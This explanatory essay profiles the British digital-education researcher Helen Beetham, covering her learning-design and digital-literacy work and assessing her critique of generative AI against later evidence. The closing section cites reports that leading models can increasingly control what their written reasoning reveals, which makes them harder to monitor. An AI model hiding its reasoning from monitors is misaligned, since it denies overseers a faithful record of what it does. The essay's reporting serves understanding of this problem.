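# Helen Beetham: her work in digital education and her critique of generative AI

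## Who is Helen Beetham, and how did she come to write about AI?

Helen Beetham is a British researcher, consultant and writer on digital education, the use of digital technology in teaching and learning. Since 2004 she has worked with Jisc, the not-for-profit body that provides UK universities and colleges with shared digital infrastructure and advice. She developed a framework of digital skills for Jisc and, with Rhona Sharpe, edited *Rethinking Pedagogy for a Digital Age*, a set text on master's courses in education. Since 2023 she has reached a wider public through *imperfect offerings*, a newsletter and podcast critical of generative AI. Generative AI systems, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of data and produce text, images, code or other media on request.

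For most of her career she has worked as an independent consultant. Universities hire such consultants on contract for particular jobs, such as reviewing a curriculum, running workshops for lecturers or drafting a digital strategy. Wonkhe, a British higher-education policy site, lists her on its contributor page as a "Consultant" and gives her specialisms as digital capability, citizenship and wellbeing, the learning experience, and curriculum design.

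### Early AI studies and the Jisc years

Beetham studied AI in the 1980s, as she recalls in *On language, language models and writing*, the first long piece in her newsletter. Most researchers were then trying to write down the rules of grammar in a form that a computer could follow, believing that symbolic thought would come soon after. Few, she writes, expected neural networks or the processing of linguistic data to solve the problem. The rule-writing failed, and money and attention moved to statistical models trained on ever larger bodies of text. Today's chatbots descend from those models. Beetham does not defend the rule-based approach she was taught. In *Lenses of Literacies*, a 2023 interview on the podcast The Tao of WAO, she discussed the period's "expert systems", programs into which people coded specialists' knowledge by hand. The main problem in designing them, she said, was deciding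 who counted as an expert.

Beetham took on a leading role in Jisc's e-Learning Programme in 2004, according to Policy Review TV's *Helen Beetham*, a speaker's biography from about 2010. In 2009 she was principal investigator, the researcher responsible for a project, on "Learning Literacies for a Digital Age". In 2009 and 2010 she also jointly held a seminar series on literacies in the digital university, backed by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Britain's public funder of social science.

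The same year, she sat on the expert panel of Beyond Current Horizons, a programme funded by the schools ministry to produce reports and scenarios to guide education policy. Its brief was education beyond 2025, according to *Educating for Uncertain Futures*, the programme entry for a keynote she gave in May 2015. By 2023, futurology made her nervous, she told the hosts of The Tao of WAO when they asked about the future of media literacy. She said she would rather look at how things had once seemed, because people tend to encounter technology as an inevitable story about the future, and knowing that the past could have gone differently gives some hope that the future could too.

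By the 2015 keynote, she had completed a year-long study of what "digital students" expected of their universities and what they found there. She was starting work on a national framework for staff's digital capabilities, and she blogged for Jisc about both projects. *Educating for Uncertain Futures* also credits her with national reports on e-portfolios (online collections of a student's work), e-learning and pedagogy, digital literacy and open educational practice.

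This work gave her a way to approach AI. She said in 2023 that digital literacy had let her move the discussion from what the technology does to what people do with it, and that she had always wanted critical awareness to be part of that. Her work had also given her a view across many institutions, including some in health education and librarianship.

Beetham has advised universities in the UK, Europe, Africa and Australasia on digital education strategy, according to her biography in the University of Oxford's *Guest speaker* notice for its 2024 teaching symposium. The biography also lists work for the EU, UNICEF, UNESCO and the Commonwealth of Learning, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes open and distance education. It gives no dates for any of this work.

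The pandemic turned her further towards critical research. In *Curation and collaboration as activism*, Beetham, Drumm and three colleagues studied FemEdTech, a feminist network of people in educational technology, and asked what so loose a network could do about inequities that the response to Covid-19 had exposed. She also interviewed more than 50 academics as they began to return to campus, mainly about what critical media literacy meant to them. They had just spent months without a physical classroom, and she told The Tao of WAO that they could see very clearly how relationships online differed from those in the room, better for some students and worse for others. She thought such moments of clarity were getting shorter. By the autumn of 2023, generative AI was already disappearing into search engines, office software and learning platforms, and the previous summer, when lecturers compared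 notes on how student essays had changed, looked to her like a brief chance to talk about it.

### University posts

Her university affiliations are harder to date than her consultancy because few of the institutions and booksellers that mention them give a job title or a year. The earliest seems to be Bristol. World of Books puts "University of Bristol, UK" after her name in its listing for the third edition of *Rethinking Pedagogy for a Digital Age*. But the author note on its page *Books by Helen Beetham (University of Bristol, UK)* describes an independent researcher and long-standing Jisc consultant, so she apparently kept working for herself, whatever her role at Bristol.

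At Wolverhampton she had the general title of researcher. *About us and how to contact each of us*, a web page she shares with three colleagues, lists that post and also describes her as an independent consultant. The page is undated but must date from 2023 or later, because it mentions a book published that year, as well as her newsletter and podcasts on generative AI. *Helen Beetham*, a student's profile of her on the site of Royal Roads University in Canada, lists the same post. None of these institutions calls her a lecturer, but in 2023 she told The Tao of WAO that she was teaching for "a couple of universities", which she did not name.

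By January 2026 Beetham was at the University of Manchester, according to *Heriot-Watt Inspiring Learning New Year Lecture 2026* (2026), Heriot-Watt University's announcement of an online lecture she gave on teachers' agency "with (and without) AI". Her Manchester research profile gives no job title or starting date, but it lists a visiting fellowship at Bath Spa from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2028.

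Beetham can therefore be called a consultant for the whole period since 2004. She can also be called a researcher throughout, in that she was running funded studies by 2009, but apart from Bristol, her first recorded university research post dates from about 2023.

### The newsletter

Beetham publishes the newsletter *imperfect offerings* on Substack. She published its first long post in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Universities were worrying about what students might now hand in, and Beetham approached the problem as a question of authorship. The journal *Nature* had just ruled that an AI tool could not be an author, since authors must answer for their work. The International Baccalaureate, which runs a school-leaving diploma, had told its students to credit the software and list it in the bibliography. Beetham sided with *Nature* and argued that teachers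 had to explain why students were writing at all before they could explain academic integrity to them.

The practical advice came second. She introduced *Student assignments in a time of language modelling* as the post she had set out to write in the first place, before finding how much she had to clear out of the way. In June 2023 she took the subject to a conference at University College London and put the transcript on the newsletter as *Writing as academic practice in an time of Generative AI* (2023). That December she gave a keynote on AI and ethics at the winter summit of the Association for Learning Technology, a UK professional body, and followed it up in *Whose ethics?*

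Beetham started a blog about critical approaches to technology in education. She wrote in a later post that she "never imagined that generative AI would fill my own horizon", though her first long post was already about language models. In the later post, she complained that even talking AI down adds to the attention it gets, and hoped that education would find its own story to tell, "so I can think about something else". Doug Belshaw, an educational technologist who first knew her through the Jisc digital literacy work, reproduced the passage in his blog post *Taking seriously the noise and free-floating anxiety*. He was most interested in what she said about the time it takes to refute nonsense.

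Beetham's weariness with AI shows in how often she publishes her newsletter, *imperfect offerings*. In June 2026, the directory Reletter listed it as weekly but counted only 52 issues, the latest ten months old. That averages just under two a month from spring 2023 to August 2025. Beetham opens one of the 2025 posts, "Artificial intelligence is the opposite of education", by apologising for the long gap and remarking that "like everyone else I'm tired of AI". The newsletter's description promises thoughts that are "not always fully formed but never auto-completed", and the issues are free to read.

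By then Beetham was writing about government policy as well as student essays. The latest issue in that directory, *Marking the Government's homework on public sector AI*, treats the UK government's AI Action Plan as a bad piece of group coursework and works through its plans for data centres, jobs, skills, schools and defence. The tone is satirical, but Beetham also did some research for it. The chipmaker Nvidia had promoted a report by the consultancy Public First on the economic benefits of data centres, and she noticed that the calculation relied on how close people were to one. She asked a planning expert about the method, who told her that planners do use it to measure access to services such as healthcare, but that its use here was at best unclear. Beetham herself objected that distance hardly matters to most people who use computing over a network. The exception is high-speed share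 trading, and she wondered, without settling the question, whether the data centres in the City of London had inflated the figures.

### The podcast and its audience

Beetham's *imperfect offerings podcast* grew out of *Generative Dialogues*, an earlier series she made with the sociologist Mark Carrigan. Its nine episodes came out between 9 January and 15 July 2025. Most are about an hour long, and Beetham provides long reading lists with them. The first guest was Dan McQuillan of Goldsmiths, University of London, whose book *Resisting AI* she had read when it came out in 2022. Audrey Watters, a historian and critic of educational technology, appeared twice within a week in February, while Elon Musk's staff were gaining access to US government data. Alistair Alexander, a climate activist and academic in Berlin, discussed data centres' use of power and water. Katie Conrad, a professor of English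 at the University of Kansas, discussed her proposed bill of rights for AI in education. The other guests were Eamon Costello, Remi Kalir, Belshaw, and Catherine Cronin and Laura Czerniewicz, who edited the collection *Higher Education for Good*.

Nearly all of them work in or around education, and most share her doubts about the industry. Belshaw's episode, the last of the nine, was something of an exception. Beetham calls him "an old friend and sometime sparring partner" and writes in her notes that they disagreed about several things. They also discussed whether "AI literacy" is a useful term.

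Audience figures for the newsletter and its audio are not public, and Reletter shows its subscriber figures only to paying customers. The newsletter's best-known endorsement is a Guardian/Observer recommendation for its "wise and thoughtful" critique of generative AI. Beetham's biographical notes at the University of Oxford in 2024 and Heriot-Watt University in 2026 mention the recommendation, but neither identifies the article or gives its date.

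The response among specialists is easier to trace. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, found Beetham's first long post through another educator. In *On language, language models and writing*, he told his readers not to miss it and called it intelligent and in many ways original. Belshaw wrote that her work on AI had filled a gap for him after Watters changed direction. In *An agenda for repurposing AI in higher education*, Carrigan called her proposals for repurposing the technology "excellent". Two of these three are collaborators or friends, so their praise is weak evidence of a wide readership. Her invitations to speak at Oxford and Heriot-Watt are rather better evidence that universities, including some that were adopting the tools, wanted to hear her argument.

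### Other recent work

Beetham also edited *Deformations of Democracy*, a 280-page volume on the political theorist David Beetham, with John Schwarzmantel. Edinburgh University Press published it in February 2025. According to the University of Manchester, she co-wrote two of its chapters, one on the UK's democratic prospects and the other on popular control "on a finite planet".

Two further chapters are about education. One, on critical perspectives in digital education research, is for the second edition of a handbook of digital higher education, whose editors include Sharpe, her former co-editor. The publisher had accepted it but not yet published it when the university compiled its list. UCL Press published the other, "Student writing as 'passing' in a time of synthetic text", in May 2026. Its title draws on an idea from the newsletter's first long post, in which she complained of student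 writing "produced only to pass as writing of a certain kind".

Beetham's own book has taken longer and has probably not yet appeared. In 2024 the University of Oxford announced that she was completing *Teaching Critical Subjects in the Digital University*, about how to develop students' critical digital literacies by teaching their subjects, which is close to what she had asked those 50 academics about. Kimberly Nevala, host of the podcast *Pondering AI*, also described the book as nearly done when she introduced Beetham in the episode *The Nature of Learning with Helen Beetham*. But the book is not in the biography that Heriot-Watt University printed in January 2026, which is otherwise almost word for word the Oxford one, or in the University of Manchester's list of her recent publications.

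## What did she contribute to learning design and digital literacy?

Beetham was known for her work in learning design and digital literacy before she wrote about AI. Learning design means planning what learners will do, why, and with which people, tools and resources. Digital literacy, which Jisc later called digital capability, means the skills, practices and judgement a person needs to learn, work and take part in society with digital technology.

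### *Rethinking Pedagogy for a Digital Age*

In the first edition of *Rethinking Pedagogy for a Digital Age* (2007), the editors, Beetham and Sharpe, argued that teaching needed rethinking because learning depends on its social setting, which had changed. Employers wanted different things, students dealt with universities differently, and people increasingly valued knowledge that computers could store. Beetham and Sharpe were answering the many teachers interested in technology whose catchphrase was "pedagogy before technology", and who argued that chalk, print and television had all been new once and had not altered how people learn. The editors did not think technology dictated what should happen next. They also worried that digitisation leaves out things such as practical skill and tacit know-how, which they suspected good teachers rely on most.

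Two of their contributors, Terry Mayes and Sara de Freitas, did not go as far. In the opening chapter, they argued that there were really no models of e-learning, only electronic enhancements of existing models of learning. They wrote that the internet was producing "a new model of education, rather than a new model of learning".

The editors' case for design is more practical. A classroom tutor who sees a task failing can regroup the students or explain it another way, but an online tutor has to think most of this through beforehand and write it down. Because students are unpredictable, however, Beetham and Sharpe held that learning "can never be wholly designed, only designed for". For the same reason, they kept some distance from the technical field known as Learning Design, which was developing a standard language for describing and sharing lessons. They left open whether generic activities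 could be moved from one setting to another.

The 2007 edition has 16 chapters, divided between models of learning and the practice of design, and 11 appendices of checklists and other tools. For the second edition, in 2013, the editors replaced or rewrote much of the book. They dropped a chapter on learning design software and added chapters on open educational resources, which anyone may reuse, and on students as producers of knowledge. Beetham wrote a new closing chapter on designing for an uncertain future.

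The third edition is dated 2020, though its opening chapter, Beetham and Sharpe's *An Introduction to Rethinking Pedagogy*, is dated 2019. Routledge, the publisher, lists the main revisions as learning analytics, curriculum change and sociocultural approaches, which treat learning as something people do together with shared tools. Learning analytics is the use of data about students' online activity to follow or predict their progress. Ben Williamson contributed a critical chapter on it, and Catherine Cronin, later a guest on Beetham's podcast, wrote about open education policy. The book no longer includes a chapter on LAMS, a program for sequencing learning activities. Judging by the chapter lists, the editors had become less interested in software for planning lessons and more wary of software that gathers data on students.

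Reviewers liked the book but disagreed about who it was for. Elisabeth Skinner, reviewing the first edition for *Learning and Teaching in Higher Education*, called Beetham's model comprehensive and her checklist useful, but thought that theory tended to overwhelm the practical material, a problem for a book meant to help ordinary teachers. A blogger who summarised the second edition chapter by chapter in 2015 likewise thought it suited learning designers better than teachers, and warned that without the underlying concepts its design tools would produce only "lots of pretty flowcharts". Drugova, Veledinskaya and Zhuravleva, in *The Role of Instructional Design in Promoting Digital Pedagogy* (2021), were warmer about the third edition and thought the pandemic had made its ideas especially relevant.

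### What is a learning activity?

Beetham has a chapter on learning activities in every edition. It was titled "An approach to learning activity design" in 2007 and "Learning activities and activity systems" by the third edition. The new title points to activity theory, which studies what people do along with the tools, rules and communities around them. In 2007 Beetham described her model as only loosely derived from that theory.

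She defines a learning activity as "a specific interaction of learner(s) with other(s)" in which they use particular tools and resources and work towards particular outcomes. Her diagram puts the activity in the middle and four components around it:

- The learners, with their needs, motives, existing skills and ways of taking part.
- The other people involved, who may support, challenge or guide them.
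- The learning environment, both physical and virtual, including tools and resources.
- The outcomes, meaning new knowledge or skills and the evidence for them.

She distinguishes the task a teacher sets from the activity, which is whatever a learner does in response. Making notes on a journal article is simple for a postgraduate, but a college student may have to practise each part of it, with feedback along the way. Designers can therefore plan the components of an activity, but nobody can fully describe it until it is over.

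Beetham had several reasons for starting with what learners do. She read decades of research as showing that the activity and its results matter most for learning. This emphasis was also common to the main theories, whether they described learning as building up skills through practice, working out one's own understanding or growing into a role. Yet reviews of virtual learning environments, the websites on which universities run their courses, had consistently found that they led teachers to design around content or course administration instead.

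Suppose a lecturer has used a weekly seminar to teach one of her sample outcomes, that students can "describe the impact of recent legislation on childcare services". Everyone reads a briefing on the new law, and four confident students do most of the talking. The course now has to go online. Uploading the briefing and opening a discussion forum would be easy, but that starts from content and a tool.

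Using Beetham's model, the lecturer would probably begin with the learning outcome, as Beetham says curriculum-based courses usually do. Students can "describe" a law by paraphrasing the briefing. If the lecturer wants them to judge the law's effects, the outcome needs a different verb and the assessment needs different evidence. Groups of five might write advice for a particular nursery and receive marks for both their discussion and the finished advice.

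The lecturer then considers the learners. One may work in a nursery and know more about it than the lecturer does. Another may have children at home and be free only after nine in the evening, which rules out a live video call. Each student could play a parent, a manager or a council inspector, so that the quiet ones have something definite to say. The design also covers other people's roles. The lecturer now steers the discussion rather than leading it, and a real nursery manager could answer questions over several days without travelling to campus.

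The environment might be a forum and a shared document. Beetham notes that online discussion lets everyone "talk" at once and leaves a record. It also requires students to write fluently and to motivate themselves to join in when they are alone, and she cites studies in which students were uncomfortable reviewing each other's work. The lecturer would need to set rules about who replies to whom and by when. Even then, one group may split the work into five pieces and never argue about anything. That group would have turned the same task into a quite different activity, and the lecturer would have to redesign the task for the following year.

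The redesign also creates more work, because six groups produce six discussions that someone has to read. Beetham says several times in the chapter that technology can offer learners more choices, but that the limit is how many skilled teachers are available to give feedback. She was also doubtful about software that diagnoses learners and adapts material to them, because it does not teach them to understand their own needs. Laurillard, who wrote the book's foreword, was much more hopeful that technology could give every student personal support.

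The model suits unplanned learning less well. Beetham acknowledged that written outcomes favour what is easy to assess and can encourage students to value only the work that earns marks. *Beetham on Learning Design* (2011), a student's notes on the chapter, adds that teachers also teach to the outcomes. Beetham proposed wording outcomes loosely enough for students to meet them in different ways and assessing the process along with the product, both of which add to the work of marking.

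### The 2009 study of digital literacy

In 2007 Beetham wrote of "today's 'digital natives'", a popular term for young people who had grown up with computers and supposedly needed little help using them. Her research over the next three years gave her reason to drop the idea.

Beetham worked with Allison Littlejohn and Lou McGill at Glasgow Caledonian University on *Learning Literacies for a Digital Age*, a study funded by Jisc. They reviewed research and existing competence frameworks, and collected over 40 examples of how colleges and universities were teaching digital skills. According to the summary of their report, *Thriving in the 21st century* (2009), the study also included 15 audits of institutions. In a later paper, the three put the number of audits at 16 and said they included 60 strategy documents.

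*Thriving in the 21st century* found that help existed but often missed the students who needed it. The library, the IT service and the study-skills office each offered its own help. Courses tended to cover digital skills in a single session for the whole year group. Central services were more personal, but students rarely used them while working on a real assignment. According to Jisc's 2009 announcement of the report, which has the same title, academics overestimated what students could do. Students also misjudged their own skills, especially in handling information, so those most in need did not turn up to voluntary sessions.

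The team recommended building digital literacy into ordinary courses and asking academics to rethink their own ways of working with knowledge. They also wanted universities to define "employability" more critically, since many used the term to justify teaching these skills without saying what it meant. *LLiDA Arrives!* (2009), a blog post written soon after publication, called the report's title "a bit glib" but the 84-page study "pretty impressive".

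There is better evidence of what universities offered than of what students learned from it. Most of the good examples came from vocational and professional courses, and the researchers admitted that their methods missed much of the rest. For example, an art lecturer who teaches students to read images may not think of this as literacy teaching, and so would not report it.

### How do students become digitally literate?

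Beetham and Sharpe wrote about students' experiences in *Rethinking Learning for a Digital Age*, a 2010 collection they edited with de Freitas. Sharpe and Beetham's chapter, *Understanding students' uses of technology for learning*, draws on nine Jisc projects in which over 200 students gave interviews or kept diaries over periods of a few weeks to 18 months. They arranged the results in a four-level pyramid.

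The bottom level of the pyramid is functional access. Some students owned a computer but lacked this access, because their laptop had a broken screen or their machine was too old to join a network. The next level is skills, from touch-typing to judging online sources. The third is practices, the habits by which students choose a tool or decide against one. One student, for example, unplugged the network cable in order to work. The top level is "creative appropriation", where students use technology for their own purposes in ways the course never suggested. One student recorded a phone tutorial and played it back while revising the document under discussion. Later versions of the pyramid call this level "identity" and sum up the four levels as "I have", "I can", "I do" and "I am".

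The pyramid is useful for working out what is holding a student back. For example, lessons in evaluating sources are of little use to someone who cannot get online. It is less convincing as a sequence everyone follows, since Sharpe and Beetham built it by sorting students' accounts and did not test whether people move through the levels in order. In their own evidence, disabled and international students had developed some of the most sophisticated strategies precisely because access was difficult for them, which complicates the idea of a fixed order.

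In a review of *Rethinking learning for a digital age*, Walker thought the collection did much to debunk myths about students' ease with technology. He singled out the difference between being able to use technology and being able to use it for learning. But he also concluded that the book shows learners to be "digitally active, agile and aware". That description fits the students Sharpe and Beetham called effective but not, by their own account, most students.

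### Frameworks and their critics

By 2010 Beetham was already critical of competence frameworks, the lists of skills that institutions use to check their courses or people use to check themselves. *Beyond competence*, a seminar paper by Beetham, Littlejohn and McGill (2012), first presented in 2010, described literacy as a social practice that people develop over a long time in particular settings. For example, a historian and an engineer do different things with data, and both will have to change what they do as their tools change. Frameworks tended to list skills in general terms, separate from the subjects in which students would use them, and rarely explained how anyone gets from one level to the next. However, the researchers credited frameworks with helping to establish digital skills as something every student was entitled to learn.

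Beetham then developed a framework for Jisc. It has six elements, with proficiency in using digital tools at the centre. Four others surround it: information, data and media literacies; digital creation, problem-solving and innovation; communication, collaboration and participation; and digital learning and development. The sixth, digital identity and wellbeing, encloses the rest. The framework is broader than most of those she had criticised. The 2010 paper had found little support for making media and had recommended more attention to online identity, and the Jisc framework covers both. Universities in the UK and abroad use it widely, according to her author biography in the *Berliner Gazette*, which gives no figures.

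Her part in DigCompEdu, the European Commission's digital competence framework for educators, is much less clear. Christine Redecker wrote the framework, which the Commission published in 2017. Beetham's biographies mention work for the EU without naming a project. Her notes for the July 2025 podcast with Belshaw, where the two discussed frameworks they had been involved with, link to DigCompEdu. That suggests she had some role in it but doesn't show what she did.

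Critics often object that frameworks of this kind make individuals responsible for things that institutions should provide, and Beetham's research gives this objection a good deal of support. The students in the Jisc projects complained of patchy wireless, heavy workloads, lecturers who could not use the software, and IT training advertised only in the rush of their first week. A student could score well on every element of a framework and still have all these problems. Beetham and colleagues had also noticed that support staff often held sophisticated views of learning, while the help students received was based on the assumption that they lacked something. A framework can still help a university find gaps in its own teaching, but giving students or staff the list is not enough.

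Beetham herself was worried about this by 2023. She told The Tao of WAO that institutions will always take a framework because it looks like a quick solution, but may not give people time to talk about technology with colleagues and students from other disciplines. She also thought that much digital literacy teaching stopped at whether a tool works for the user. She wanted people to then ask what they could make with it, and after that how it looks to those who build it, profit from it or do not use it. She admitted that these last questions were the hardest because they call for so many kinds of expertise.

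She and Belshaw returned to the subject in the first half of the 2025 podcast, asking whether their old frameworks were still relevant. Beetham said they reached no simple solutions. Belshaw, who had written a book about his own framework, has since defended frameworks on his blog, Open Thinkering, as "useful approximations" while rejecting what he calls "framework fundamentalism". He had recently helped make another for the BBC's research department.

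## What does she say generative AI is, and does the evidence support her?

Beetham's model of a learning activity starts with what people do and treats technology as part of the setting, and she looks at generative AI in much the same way. In *How not to talk about AI in education* (2024), a post for a London School of Economics blog, she objects to five common ways of talking about AI: as a specific technology, an intelligence, a collaborator, a model of the world and the future of work. The EU and the OECD, for example, define AI so broadly that the term covers rule-based programs and routine data processing as well as ChatGPT. She prefers to call AI a "socio-technical project", which includes the investors, managers and workers as well as the software. She argues that since the 1830s, "intelligence" in this project has meant "whatever can be taken from skilled work and invested in technologies".

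### Expertise as data

The date refers to Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers and also wrote about factories. *Charles Babbage's precursor to Mechanical Turk* (Carrigan, 2015) reproduces an account of where Babbage found his method. In the 1790s the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony needed tables of logarithms. He reduced the calculations to additions and subtractions and gave scores of people who knew little mathematics easy instructions for doing them. Babbage heard about this in Paris and thought of a way "to manufacture logarithms as one manufactures pins". Once a skilled calculation is broken into additions and subtractions, either cheap labour or a machine can do it.

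Beetham takes the idea through Harry Braverman, an American Marxist writer on work. In *After Expertise*, her essay for the *Berliner Gazette*, she describes his "Babbage Principle" as separating the labour process from the worker's skills. This conflates two of his ideas. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman used the Babbage principle to explain how an employer saves on wages by splitting up a skilled job and paying a skilled rate only for the difficult parts. The separation of work from workers' skills comes from his account of Frederick Taylor's scientific management. Beetham's argument needs both ideas, because she wants to explain why data work is cheap and how the company ends up with the know-how.

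She applies them to language models roughly as follows. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, some of it expert and much of it in copyright. Training turns the text into billions of numbers that record how words occur together. The resulting model is not yet very useful, so the developers pay people to rank and correct its answers and to write good ones for it to imitate. Customers then add their own knowledge by writing long prompts and connecting the model to their organisation's documents. People with some expertise have contributed at every stage, but none of them can see the whole, and the owners rent the result back to them by subscription.

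One of her examples is lesson plans written by chatbots. She told Pondering AI that some of these plans are thought-provoking, and that the thought comes from teachers. Their materials went into the training data, she said, and some of them now do data work themselves. The UK government had recently commissioned a pool of data covering the national curriculum. The pool would include anonymised records of pupils' progress, which teachers had spent many hours compiling.

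In *Labour in the middle layer*, from 2023, Beetham says she had assumed that the models turned existing text into new text through statistical pattern-finding alone. Then she read in the financial press that contractors working on Google's chatbot Bard were checking its answers under time limits. One of their sample tasks concerned the right dose of a blood-pressure drug. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, were quietly passing some of theirs to ChatGPT. Beetham concluded that human labour was "intrinsic to how the models generate text".

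Beetham thinks low wages only partly explain why companies divide this work so finely and keep it secret. The other reason, she thinks, is that the belief in "emergent" machine intelligence depends on treating people's ratings as one more statistical input. She writes that "the magic starts to evaporate" if the raters are making sense of what they read.

This last step is the weakest. Raters do interpret what they read, but they do so during training. The chatbot then applies their judgement, without their involvement, to questions that no rater has seen.

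Downes made a related objection. He recommended the piece for its examples and accepted as literally true Beetham's closing claim that automation is not inevitable but a way of "restructuring and disciplining future labour". But he compared data work to construction rather than to a service like waiting tables, which has to be repeated for every meal, because data workers leave behind something that lasts, the model. He also expected more and more of this building work to become automatic.

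His comparison answers Beetham's suggestion that the models are a kind of illusion with people hidden inside. It is a much weaker answer to her argument about ownership, since a building also stands long after its builders have been paid, and someone else collects the rent. As for whether the work would dwindle, Beetham said in 2025 that it was growing and becoming more specialised, with AI companies hiring doctors, lawyers and programmers to write out answers. The Pulitzer Center likewise reports that companies developing "reasoning" models want more technical and precise data. One of the workers it describes, a South African it calls Tasneem, spends much of her day refreshing a screen. For one project, workers had to post an elephant emoji to get work, and those who were too slow got none.

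Writing in August 2026, Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, still called the work an essential part of building AI systems. The poor conditions are not confined to poor countries. AWU-CWA, a technology workers' union, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15, and found the same problems. Pay varies a good deal within the trade. According to a *Guardian* article that Casilli (2025) quotes in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*, people who moderate chatbots' answers are paid more than data labellers in Nairobi or Bogotá but far less than engineers in California.

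These reports support Beetham on how people work and how much companies still need them, but none measures how much of a model's ability comes from the raters. In mathematics and programming, where software can often check whether an answer is right, Downes's prediction looks better than hers.

### The guardrails on Gemini

Beetham's main case study on safety is *Who pays for 'authenticity'?*, from early 2024. Google's chatbot Gemini had been producing obviously wrong historical pictures, including groups of America's Founding Fathers with no white people in them and ethnically diverse Nazi soldiers. It also refused some innocent requests. Google withdrew the feature. Beetham used the episode to ask what a "guardrail" is, and found three things that companies do.

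Retraining a model can reduce its bias. Researchers retrained a version of the language model BERT using pairs of sentences about gender, and the new model, called Zari, gave less biased responses. But that was a small project. Beetham reports that doing the same for the largest models would be either impossibly expensive or impossible, depending on whom one asks. A bias is a regular pattern in the data like any other, and removing it can make the model worse at something else.

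Companies can also pay people to rate outputs, then train the model to produce more like the ones that scored well. The instructions for raters have become so detailed that writing them is now an industry. Beetham considered this method slow, and noted that raters had complained on internet forums of exhaustion.

The quick method is a hidden prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company writes in ordinary language and the model processes before it responds to a user. Most observers assumed that Google was adding words about racial diversity to requests for pictures of people. That would correct a known bias towards white faces for a request such as "a group of doctors", but it makes pictures of "the Founding Fathers" historically inaccurate unless someone has thought of the exception or the model can infer it.

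Beetham calls guardrails "ad hoc and fragile" for several reasons. A new rule can change responses that people would consider unrelated to it, and a company can rewrite the rules overnight, under political pressure or at a new chief executive's whim. A university that adapts a general model for its students may weaken the model's existing safeguards. Choosing training data carefully does not guarantee safe responses either. Meta trained its model Galactica on scientific papers, but closed it to the public within days because it was producing racist and conspiratorial text.

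Her claim that safety is a cost firms resist has less evidence behind it. She points out that every extra rule slows the model down, and that developers were demanding models without them. Google cut its trust and safety team within days of withdrawing the image feature, and Meta was reportedly considering fewer safeguards for its next model. All this suggests that firms are under pressure to reduce safeguards. But Google's bad safeguards also embarrassed it and led it to withdraw a product, which is a commercial reason to build better ones.

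Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has since published research on how to do so. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the test put them in a very different situation from advising someone else. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. When the researchers instead trained a model on cases like those in the test, it did better on the test but not on separate audits.

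This is a much deeper intervention than slipping words into a request, and Beetham's 2024 case is now a poor guide to the methods available. It is more useful on their reliability, where "fragile" still seems a fair word. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's own researchers that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

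### Had progress stalled?

By mid-2025 Beetham believed the technology had stopped improving. In *Artificial intelligence is the opposite of education* she wrote that the industry had moved from promising better models to telling people to put up with the ones they had. She said that Meta's Llama had stalled, GPT-4.5 had disappointed and fabrications were getting worse. She added that the industry was running out of data, and that bigger models would not help much anyway.

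She was wrong about this. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require the solver to work out a new rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it when François Chollet and colleagues published the test in May 2025, a few weeks before Beetham's post. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The research group Epoch AI combines many such tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its estimate, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so models were improving while Beetham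 was writing. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous one.

Beetham may have been right that making models bigger was bringing smaller gains. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, had accounted for most of the recent progress. But she wrongly assumed that there was no other way to improve the models.

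In *Turing's unreliable test*, Beetham argues that developers game the benchmarks and that the questions leak into the training data, so a model may score well because it has already seen the material. This is a real problem with benchmarks, but it does not apply to questions that nobody had answered, because there were no solutions for a model to copy. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers, is false. A month later Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that is an algebraic relative of P versus NP.

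### Reasoning, explanation and truth

The proofs also bear on her claim that models neither reason nor explain. For this claim, Beetham relied on two papers by Apple researchers. The first, from 2024, found that models replicate reasoning steps from their training data. The second, from 2025, found that "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can collapse suddenly on complex problems and keep working on simple ones after finding the solution. She called the written steps "plausible explanations for plausible responses", and noted that companies pay data workers to write sample explanations and rate the models' attempts. She argued that scholars can check and challenge one another's methods, but that nobody can do this with a model.

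For mathematics this is no longer true. Both companies published versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the ones before. Anyone can run the check, and people with the training can read the argument. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs of that result within days. Beetham thought models ruled out this kind of scholarly exchange.

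She allows that the models contain reasoning of a sort. She calls them "new regimes for coordinating the work of reason", meaning that the reasoning belongs to the data workers, engineers and users whose efforts the model combines. This fits a chatbot's advice on a common problem reasonably well, but it fits the 2026 mathematical results badly. When Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a solution to a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

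The evidence better supports Beetham's claims about what goes on inside a model. Checking a proof establishes that the argument is sound, but not how the model found it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning reveals. Her warning against taking written reasoning as a faithful record has become more important since 2025.

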